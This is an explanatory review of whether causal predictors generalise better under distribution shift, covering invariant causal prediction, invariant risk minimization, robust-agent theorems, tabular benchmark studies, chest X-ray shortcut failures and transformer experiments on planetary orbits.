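The worst-case theorem is useful only to someone who knows which inputs are causes. In 2016 Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed a method for finding some of them, called *invariant causal prediction*. If causes have a stable relation to the target, a researcher with data from several environments can look for stable relations and use them to infer causes. As Bühlmann explains, the method tests each possible set of inputs to see whether the target's distribution, given those inputs, is the same in all the environments. It then reports only the inputs that belong to every set that passes.

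Suppose a researcher has plenty of data on C, Y and S from two clinics. If the second clinic's patients got larger doses of the germ, the distribution of Y differs between the clinics, so predicting Y from no inputs fails the test. S alone also fails, because the same fever suggests a more severe infection at the second clinic. C alone passes, and so do C and S together. C is the only input in both passing sets, so the method correctly reports it as a cause.

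If instead the clinics differ only in their thermometers, the empty set of inputs passes the test, because Y has the same distribution in both clinics. That set contains no inputs, so the method reports none. Peters and colleagues proved that, with tests at the usual 5% level, there is at least a 95% probability that every input the method reports is a direct cause. The theorem does not guarantee that the method will find all the causes, or even any.

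This caution makes the method a poor way to build predictors. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that if all the environments are identical, it uses no inputs, whereas a forecaster would want to use all of them. Among the sets of inputs that pass, they prefer the one that predicts best, even if it includes non-causal inputs. But they warn that passing in the training environments cannot show that a relation will hold in a new one. They believe nobody can prove anything useful about an unseen environment without assuming that it will, or something similar.

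Invariant causal prediction also needs meaningful variables, and a photograph supplies only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* in 2019 to deal with this. Their method looks for a summary of the inputs for which the same final rule is best in every training environment. In their version of the worked example, any summary that keeps the symptom would fail this test, because the best weight on the symptom is different in each environment. Minimising the largest error across the training environments would still reward use of the symptom, because Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the errors.

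Finding such a summary exactly is very hard, so they use an approximation. The training program multiplies the model's output by a number fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if a slightly larger or smaller number would reduce the error in any environment. Their best-known test uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test.

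In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduce this task to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour, so that they can calculate the best rules exactly. Ordinary training produces a rule that follows colour and is wrong on 90% of test cases. The invariant rule follows shape and is wrong on 25%. The approximate method finds the invariant rule here.

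With slightly different numbers, the approximate method doesn't find the invariant rule. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, the shape agrees with the label 90% of the time. The colour agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test. The test error (half the mean squared error) is 0.18 for the invariant rule, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the approximate method. The method's penalty measures only whether rescaling the output would help, so some rules that use the colour incur no penalty. The approximation can fail even with infinitely many training environments.

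Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found problems with the exact method too. They assume that the model sees only a mixture of hidden features, some of which keep a fixed relation to the label while others change between environments. If the mixture is linear, the method finds the best invariant rule when there are more training environments than dimensions of changing features. Otherwise, it relies on the changing features. If the background of a photograph can vary in 500 independent ways, a developer would need at least 501 environments.

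For more complicated mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some rule behaves almost exactly like the invariant one near the training data and almost exactly like one learned by ordinary training far from it. The method gives this rule a nearly perfect score, but the rule is almost always wrong when the changing features reverse their relation to the label. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a rule. Still, the method was meant to give developers reason to expect success in distant conditions, and it gives them very little. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that several later variants have the same faults.

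### Which way the causes run

Developers often know of a feature that should not affect a model's answers. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a model *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature, and everything in the input that the feature influences, would not change the model's answer. They show that the right way to train such a model depends on whether the input causes the target or the target causes the input.

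In one example, a model reads a product review and predicts how many people will vote it helpful, so the text influences the votes. The developer doesn't want the reviewer's positive or negative tone to matter. In another, a model reads a film review and predicts its star rating, and the developer doesn't want the film's genre to matter. In this case, the reviewer's opinion influences the text.

Nobody can observe the same review with a different genre, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that developers can check in ordinary data. For the product reviews, if tone and votes are associated only through a common cause, the predictions must have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. For the film reviews, the distributions for different genres need to match only among films with the same star rating.

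Developers can't use these conditions interchangeably. Suppose 80% of the comedies in a data set have high ratings, but only 40% of the horror films do. A perfect model would predict high ratings twice as often for comedies as for horror films. It would meet the condition for film reviews but fail the one for product reviews, so a developer who enforced the product-review condition would have to make the model worse. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model can meet the right one without being counterfactually invariant.

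Under further assumptions, Veitch and colleagues prove that the counterfactually invariant model that performs best in training remains the best counterfactually invariant model when the non-causal association changes. But a model that isn't counterfactually invariant may have a better worst case. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers. A model that ignores everything tone influences has to ignore the extra detail, even though that detail would help predict votes under all conditions. Protecting a model against one unwanted feature can therefore mean discarding a genuine cause.

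### Agents that know what has changed

All these theorems are about a single rule that has to work in every environment. A doctor who knows the thermometers are broken would stop using them until someone repaired them. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent has to know to adapt like this.

In these theorems, an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Prediction is a special case, in which the decision is a guess and the payoff is its accuracy. Someone then changes the environment and tells the agent what changed, and the agent has to choose well without further training. Being told makes the task easier, so an agent that has to detect changes for itself needs at least as much knowledge as one that is told.

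The changes are *local interventions*, each of which alters a variable's value regardless of the values of other variables. Examples are fixing a value, adding 3 to it, or swapping yes and no. The set also includes mixtures, which apply one intervention with some probability and another otherwise. The agent has to cope with changes to variables it never observes.

Richens and Everitt measure success by *regret*, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible one in the same environment. Regret differs from worst-case error. In the thermometer example, the rule that always uses C has the lowest worst-case error, but whenever the thermometers work, its error is 1 when 0.2 was possible, a regret of 0.8. To have no regret, an agent must use the symptom when it is reliable and ignore it otherwise.

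The first theorem in "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" is about an agent with zero regret under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, the agent's decisions under these interventions are enough to identify the causal links and probabilities for all the variables that influence the payoff. The second theorem allows some regret. The recovered model is then approximate and may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret while the regret is small. The third theorem proves the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well under all these interventions.

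### Recovering the causes from the choices

The proof is a procedure for querying the agent. It can be illustrated with probabilities from an example in Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn is wet or dry, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The lawn is dry 70% of the time when the sprinkler is off and 10% of the time when it is on. The agent bets optimally, and an investigator who doesn't know these probabilities wants to recover them from its bets.

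The investigator announces a mixed intervention. With probability q, someone turns the sprinkler off and does nothing else. Otherwise, someone soaks the lawn with a hose. The expected payoffs are

bet on dry: 0.7q

bet on wet: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

When q is small, the agent bets on wet. As the investigator raises q, the agent switches to dry when the two payoffs are equal, at q = 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The investigator sees only the switch, but can use it to calculate x, the unknown chance of a dry lawn. The switch comes when xq = 1 − xq, so x = 1/(2q) = 0.7.

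Next the investigator does the same with the sprinkler on. The agent now prefers to bet on wet, so the alternative intervention is to dry the lawn. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which gives a 90% chance of a wet lawn and a 10% chance of a dry one. Turning the sprinkler on lowers the chance of a dry lawn from 70% to 10%, so the sprinkler affects the lawn.

The investigator can then work out how often the sprinkler runs when nobody touches it. If the agent's switching point shows that the lawn is normally dry 52% of the time, and r is the share of the time that the sprinkler is on, then 0.7(1 − r) + 0.1r = 0.52, so r is 0.3. In larger environments, the procedure starts with the variables that affect the payoff directly, then finds their causes, then the causes of those. An agent with some regret switches a little too early or too late, so the recovered probabilities are less exact.

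### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt assume that the investigator knows the payoff function and the variables, and that these variables include every common cause. They also assume that no single policy is best under all circumstances, because an agent with such a policy would never need to adapt. The words "almost all" exclude finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. An agent that optimizes only the average would never react to such a variable.

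The theorems' most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision does not change anything in the environment that affects the payoff. This holds for a classifier whose answers nobody acts on, but not for a robot or a central bank.

Data on two variables, however plentiful, generally cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions. But the theorem implies that an agent that adapts to every local change in both would reveal through its choices which one is the cause. So no training method can reliably produce such an agent from those data alone.

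The theorem requires robustness to a huge number of changes. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two), so ten such variables allow more than a million combinations, not counting mixtures. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment, and who must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases affect symptoms. The example is convincing for a doctor who can handle any treatment, but a doctor who will only ever see two kinds of ward could memorise what to do in each.

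The theorem doesn't cover a model that faces only a few changes. If the only possible change in the thermometer example is that the thermometers break, an agent needs just two formulas, 0.2C + 0.8S for working thermometers and C for broken ones. It could get both by fitting data from each situation, without learning which variable causes which. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which studies agents that pursue many different goals, proves that an agent can act optimally without learning how the world responds to its actions if its goals depend only on immediate results.

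Richens and Everitt's theorem does not show that a causal model exists as a separate part inside the agent. An agent that used an enormous table listing the best decision for every change would satisfy the theorem. They correctly write that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but the phrase "learned a causal model" suggests something closer to understanding than they prove.

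### Agents that affect their environment

In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) drop the assumption that an agent's decisions don't affect its environment. In one example, an agent controls a sprinkler and earns a reward when the grass is wet, minus a penalty for using water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its decision affects whether the grass is wet, which in turn affects its reward. They prove that an investigator can still recover the causal model from the agent's choices, by a similar search for switching points. They also extend the method to sequences of decisions and to several agents in one environment. Under certain conditions, the investigator can work out the best policies for all the other agents from a single robust agent.

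In the workshop version of the extension, the investigator must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. The method therefore recovers the rest of the environment, but not the immediate effects of the agent's own actions, which distinguish this case from the earlier one. It also assumes that the agent makes perfect choices. A shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), describes extending the method to agents with some regret as work in progress.

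## Whether causal predictors hold up better on real data

A rule built on causes has the smallest worst-case error when everything else can change without limit. Patients, voters and workers differ much less than that from place to place, so whether causal rules do better in practice depends on how they differ.

Early comparisons used images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods on seven data sets. Each data set covered several *domains*, which are different sources or settings, such as photographs and sketches. When the researchers carefully ran ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training examples, it matched or beat the methods designed for new domains. Both researchers had helped to invent one of those methods, invariant risk minimization, which did no better than ordinary training.

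That result is about training methods, not inputs, because nobody can sort pixels into causes and effects. Researchers can sort the inputs by hand when the data is a table of named facts about people.

### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a yes-or-no target, and in each they kept back at least one domain that the models never saw in training. Six of the tasks show the range:

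| Target | Unseen domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voted for president | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Unemployed | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Diabetes | People of other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | Patients on Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

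Nastl and Hardt called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the target could hardly affect it. Their larger "arguably causal" set adds features that may also be effects of the target, and features that plausibly affect it. Anti-causal features are almost certainly effects of the target. To sort the features, they consulted published research, government sources and a doctor.

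For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can make people gain weight and people often change their habits after a diagnosis. The anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease, strokes and having health insurance, which people with diabetes have more reason to buy.

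For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed to withstand distribution shift. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also used causal methods, including invariant risk minimization. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and tuned every model on the training domains alone.

### What they found

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both inside and outside the training domain. Models that used only arguably causal features came next, and those that used only strictly causal features came last. Some of these models may have tied, but neither causal selection clearly won in any task.

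The gaps vary a great deal between tasks. In the plots for diabetes and unemployment, all the results in the new domain are within about one percentage point of each other, including those of a model that gives everyone the same answer. For income, the results range from roughly 60% to 80%.

In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy when moved to a new domain than the models with all features did. They lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted that everyone would survive.

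In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the most common answer. Age, sex, race and place of birth all affect income, for example, but they leave most of its variation unexplained. So the study partly compares models that use a lot of information about the target with models that use little. But developers usually face that same choice, because few data sets record most of a target's causes.

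Most surprisingly, adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had them. Models that used only the anti-causal features did no better in the training domains than always giving the same answer, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. One possible reason is that accuracy depends only on the final yes or no. High blood pressure might raise someone's chance of diabetes from 13% to 25%, which leaves "no" as the best guess, but combined with other evidence it might raise the chance above 50% and change the answer.

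The causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also ran algorithms that search for causes in the data. Invariant causal prediction reported a cause in only one of the six tasks they tried it on. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect.

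Nastl and Hardt had probably sorted some features wrongly, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check how much this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added others to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Almost none of these selections did better than using all the features. The exception, which Nastl and Hardt could not explain, was a task about whether students at a new school would answer a question correctly. Models did better on it without the feature that records which skill the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exception doesn't support selecting features for being causal.

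### Were the causal features stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that Nastl and Hardt's study did not meet the conditions under which theory favours causal rules. They looked at three tasks with especially large gaps, on income, voting and public health insurance. Many features labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the largest concept shifts, meaning that their relation to the target differed most between domains. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either mislabelled some features or lacked data on other causes.

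Missing causes can easily produce this pattern, because leaving out an input whose effect is the same everywhere can make the relation a model learns from the remaining data unstable. Suppose 60% of graduates and 20% of other people have high incomes in every region, but 30% of people are graduates in one region and 50% in another. A model that includes graduation as an input needs no change to work in the second region. A model trained in the first region without that input would predict that 32% of people in the second have high incomes, when the actual figure is 40%.

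A cause can also have different effects in different domains. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

Machlanski and colleagues also suggest that the study should have checked whether each feature was stable before using it. But checking this for a new domain requires cases from that domain with known targets, and a developer who has enough of those could train on them.

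They support their reply with a simulation in which

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

Here x is the input they call causal, r is a set of inputs they call non-causal, and s is 1 in training. A rule that uses all the inputs predicts better than one that uses x alone if s is still 1 in the test, but worse if s becomes −1.

Simple numbers show how large the change must be. Let r be a single input, let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. The rule fitted to all the inputs is x + r, and the two mean squared errors are

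all inputs: (s − 1)² + 1

x alone: s² + 1.

When s is 1, the model that uses r has an error of 1, and the model that leaves it out has an error of 2. When s is −1, the errors are 5 and 2. They are equal when s is 0.5, so leaving r out reduces the error only if r loses more than half its effect.

Machlanski and colleagues misinterpret their simulation, though. It shows that an input whose effect reverses does harm, whether or not it is a cause. Because r appears in the equation that generates y, changing r from outside would change y, which makes r a cause of y by the usual definition. The rule they call causal therefore omits some of the causes. Flipping s also changes the process that produces y, which the theorems in favour of causal rules require to stay fixed. If the sign of a flipped instead, a rule that used only r would predict better.

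Their point also holds in a better example, where the input that reverses really is non-causal. It uses the cause C, target Y and symptom S from earlier, but reverses the symptom in the test, so that S = −Y + V. The error of the rule 0.2C + 0.8S rises from 0.2 to 5.96, while the error of the rule using only C stays at 1. It remains uncertain how often anything like this happens outside a simulation.

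### Do the benchmarks test the right changes?

On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training domain also tend to be more accurate in a new one. When researchers plot each model's two accuracies against each other, the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern they call *accuracy on the line*. The line would tend to fall if accurate models often relied on correlations that reversed in new domains.

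Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is a fault of the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on unstable correlations, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited had the pattern. They recommend using data that span a large natural change, such as a pandemic.

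Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such benchmarks miss. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis and may be a reliable sign of it at every hospital, but it doesn't help identify undiagnosed patients, who are the ones who need the model. A benchmark that only compared hospitals might never reveal this problem.

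Whether the benchmarks are faulty depends on what they are used for. A researcher who wants to rank methods for avoiding shortcuts needs data sets where shortcuts fail. But methods that avoid shortcuts will win almost by construction on such data sets, so she can't use the results to estimate how often avoiding shortcuts helps. The benchmarks with accuracy on the line are some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon between regions, surveys and hospitals. This evidence is fairly weak, because researchers chose those data sets largely for their availability, and nobody has drawn a representative sample of the changes that models encounter in use.

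Average accuracy can also rise when accuracy falls for the group that includes most patients. Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 70% to 90% for 40% of patients and lowers it from 85% to 80% for the other 60%. Overall accuracy rises from 79% to 84%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. They trained many models in one setting, tested them in another, and used an algorithm to find subsets of the test cases on which the models that were more accurate in the first setting did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test cases. Jarvis, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

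It is easy to read too much into these percentages, because the algorithm used the models' answers to choose the patients. With enough models and patients, such a search would find a subset like this by luck. The failures also followed medical categories, which is more convincing evidence. For instance, models that had improved overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest, and a hospital could check that on new patients.

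### Shortcuts that broke

The best-known failures on real data come from chest X-rays. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection using about 158,000 images from three American sources. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The team trained a model on images from both places and measured its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources but 0.815 on images from the third, Indiana University.

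Zech and colleagues then ranked the combined test images only by which of the two sources they came from, which gave an AUC of 0.861. Their networks could identify an image's source more than 99.9% of the time, so any model they trained could have used this information. The source helped predict pneumonia in the mixed population but not in Indiana, where all the patients came from one place.

Models for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays were a more extreme case. Early in the pandemic, researchers often got X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained models on such data. The models had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but only about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Their analysis suggested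 that the models relied on features such as text markers and the position of the patients' shoulders.

Both examples involve older networks, but newer vision models still respond to such marks. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one "attention head", a component that gives more weight to some parts of an image than to others. The head concentrated on annotations near the corners instead of the lungs 62% of the time on 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of the time on 200 NIH X-rays. Two other models had similar heads. Showing where the head concentrated doesn't establish that the diagnosis depends on the annotation, or that accuracy would fall without it.

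Recent experiments measure the harm from shortcuts more directly by deliberately building them into the training data. *MIMM-X* (2025) describes chest X-ray models trained on data in which patients' sex and age were correlated with fluid around the lungs. When the researchers reversed these correlations in the test data, most methods fell to around 50% accuracy. Their own method was 70.4% accurate, but developers have to specify which correlations to remove.

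*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports a similar test on text, with three kinds of planted shortcut in each of three data sets. Compared with ordinary training, invariant risk minimization lost between 2.2 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy while the shortcut still worked, and gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points when it reversed. The method therefore improves average accuracy if the probability of a reversal is above about 4% in the most favourable combination of these figures, or about 63% in the least favourable. So although it brought no benefit in Nastl and Hardt's tasks, it can be well worth using when a reversal is likely.

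### Equal scores, different rules

In the planted examples, a developer has to give up some accuracy on the training distribution to get a more robust rule. Sometimes the developer doesn't have to, because training could have produced many rules with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues at Google call this *underspecification* in "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020).

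They introduce it with a standard epidemic model. Early on, the growth rate of infections is the rate at which each infected person infects others minus the rate at which people recover. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. The two rates might be 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.6 and 0.4, and both pairs fit the early data equally well. But with the first pair about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 6%. Both versions describe infection and recovery as causes of the case numbers, so a causal form alone doesn't solve the problem.

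D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Across the 50, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on coarsely pixelated versions. Networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs also differed more from one another on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test pictures.

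Some researchers recommend *stress tests*, which check a model on cases chosen to resemble particular changes it may encounter. A developer with 50 equally accurate models can keep the one that is most accurate on pixelated images without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. But she has to anticipate the change, and a model that passes one stress test may fail another.

### Which changes favour which rule

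Rules that use every available input do best when domains differ mainly in who or what they contain. Nastl and Hardt point out that if only the frequency of each combination of features changes, the best possible classifier in one domain is also the best in every other. Modern methods often come close to that classifier on tables with few features, so leaving inputs out can only lose information. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes "diversity shift", in which new kinds of input appear, from "correlation shift", in which the relationship between features and labels changes. It reports that research had long concentrated on data sets dominated by diversity shift.

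Causal rules have an advantage when the relation between a non-causal input and the target changes, but only if the change is large. Nastl and Hardt simulated data with causes, effects, correlates and hidden common causes, then shifted one part at a time by up to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. Causal features gave the best accuracy only when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of the target. The shifts moved variables up or down but did not reverse any correlation, so the simulations did not test the most harmful kind of change.

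*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods for removing unstable signals work best when the signal is simple and changes a lot, as the colour of a digit does, and less well when many subtle features change together. More training data can also reduce the accuracy lost by relying on unstable signals. In one version of the coloured-digits test, a model trained in the ordinary way on 500 examples was 13 percentage points less accurate in the new domain than a model that saw only grey digits. With 2,000 examples, the difference was 3 points.

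When the way causes affect the outcome changes, both causal and non-causal rules can become less accurate, and the rule that relies less on the changed relation predicts better.

Nastl and Hardt name two medical tasks where causal modelling might still help. One involves pneumonia patients with asthma, whose low death rate came from the intensive care they received. The other comes from a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its record-keeping software, and the accuracy of models trained on the raw entries dropped sharply. Models lost surprisingly little accuracy if experts had first grouped the entries that measured the same bodily quantity. Nastl and Hardt say this could count as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation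 is that quantities such as heart rate kept their meaning when the software changed, and the experts knew which entries recorded them.

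## Whether accurate prediction leads to the underlying law

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to choose well under every local change must have the information contained in a causal model. Developers never train for that many changes. They mostly reward accuracy on one dataset, and people disagree about whether a sufficiently accurate model will learn the causal rule anyway. Astronomy is the usual example, because astronomers could predict the planets' positions long before anyone knew what moved them.

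### Three ways to predict a planet

In the second century, Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre of the universe. In his system, a planet moves around a small circle called an epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. By adjusting the sizes and speeds of the circles, he could match the planets' observed positions fairly well. This fit was poor evidence that the circles existed, because enough epicycles can approximate almost any repeating path.

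Johannes Kepler found in the early 1600s that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and moves faster when it is nearer the sun. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force. The sun and a planet attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The Transmitter's essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* claims that predictions "barely improved" when Newton's theory replaced Ptolemy's. This is misleading because Kepler's tables of 1627 had already cut the worst errors for Mars from several degrees to a fraction of a degree. But the claim is nearly right about the step from Kepler to Newton if nothing disturbs the planet, because both theories then give the same positions.

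Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law differ when something disturbs an orbit. If the sun's mass suddenly doubled, we could not work out the Earth's new path from Kepler's ellipses alone. Newton's law implies that the Earth would swing in to a third of its present distance from the sun and back out every 141 days or so. In a less drastic case, Alexis Clairaut used Newton's law in 1758 to calculate that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet by about 20 months. The comet arrived within about a month of his date.

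### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to learning Newton's laws by itself. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and converted the planets' positions into sequences totalling 20 billion *tokens*, the units such a network takes as input. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

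The researchers designed a test called an *inductive bias probe* to find out what the network had learned. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when several fit the data. A physicist who saw a few values of an unfamiliar quantity, for example, would probably guess that it depends on masses, distances and velocities. To test whether a network has the same bias, the researchers train it a little further on a small invented data set whose answers depend only on the true state of the system, then check its answers to new cases. They repeat the process with many such data sets.

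The simplest version uses a marker on a row of five squares. A network first trains on long strings of moves (left, right or stay), and the true state is the square where the marker ends up. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled strings. Then they measure two things:

- **Respecting state:** how consistently the network gives the same label to strings that end on the same square.
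- **Distinguishing state:** how consistently, across many random labellings, it avoids treating different squares as if they were the same.

Both measures are needed because a network that gave every string the same label would respect state perfectly without distinguishing any states. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, although its predicted next moves were always legal.

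The results for the board game Othello help explain this. The transformer's top choice was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62 on the two measures, no better than a network without the earlier training. It was especially likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Such a network has kept as much of the board as it needs to predict moves, and training on that task does little to make it keep the rest.

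For the orbits, the true state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Two solar systems almost never share a state exactly, so Vafa and colleagues checked whether the network gave similar answers for similar states. It often did not, and it also gave similar answers for very different states.

They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force. It trained on the true force at 1% of the points on our planets' orbits and predicted the force at the other points badly. They also trained it on forces from thousands of other solar systems, and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on a mass but not on distance, and in another it was proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). For comparison, the researchers used a simple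 method that guessed each force from the two most similar known states. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's guesses in all five samples.

The formulas are good evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence about what they do follow. If the predictions are erratic, the program will fit the errors differently in each sample, so the formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity.

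Two of the other tests largely answer another possible objection, that the comparison was unfair to the network. The simple method received each planet's mass as an input, but the network couldn't work out that mass from the positions, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit. In the test on our own planets, the researchers rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses, and it did about as badly.

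A more important limit is that the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Every orbit was therefore an exact ellipse, and a model could predict the data perfectly without using a force. The experiment shows that training for accuracy may not lead to Newton's law when Kepler's description fits just as well. It doesn't show what would happen with data that Kepler's description doesn't fit, such as the paths of comets that pass near Jupiter.

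### Curve-fitting or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traced the failure to two design choices: how the network received positions and how many earlier positions it could use.

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had only partly learned this. When they tried to read a coordinate from the network's internal code for each bin, they could account for 86% of its variation. The internal code preserved the rough shape of an orbit but scrambled the detail, and a network without accurate distances can hardly compute a force that depends on distance. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins increased the data needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about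 2.2.

Giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem, but the network predicts a long orbit by using its own predictions as inputs, so small errors build up, sometimes until the predicted planet falls into the sun. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs, which taught the network to correct such errors. It then predicted better than networks with bins.

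Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law when it could use 100 earlier positions. From its internal activity, Liu and colleagues could account for 99.8% of the variation in the dimensions of the ellipse, but only about 90% of the variation in the forces. When they let the network use only two positions, the figures were about 90% for the dimensions and 99.9% for the forces.

Two positions are enough for Newton's method because of a simple approximation:

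next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. The acceleration depends only on the current position. For a circular orbit of radius 1, with the time step of 0.2 that Liu and colleagues used, the formula predicts the planet's next position to within about 0.0001.

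The network that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately than the one that learned Newton's law, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its being less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose between them by held-out accuracy would therefore have discarded the network that learned Newton's law. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that the network needed a few simple assumptions that match the physical world, rather than more data or a larger network. But Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Someone looking for an unknown law would have to guess which assumption to make, though "the next state depends only on the recent past" would be a sensible first guess in much of physics.

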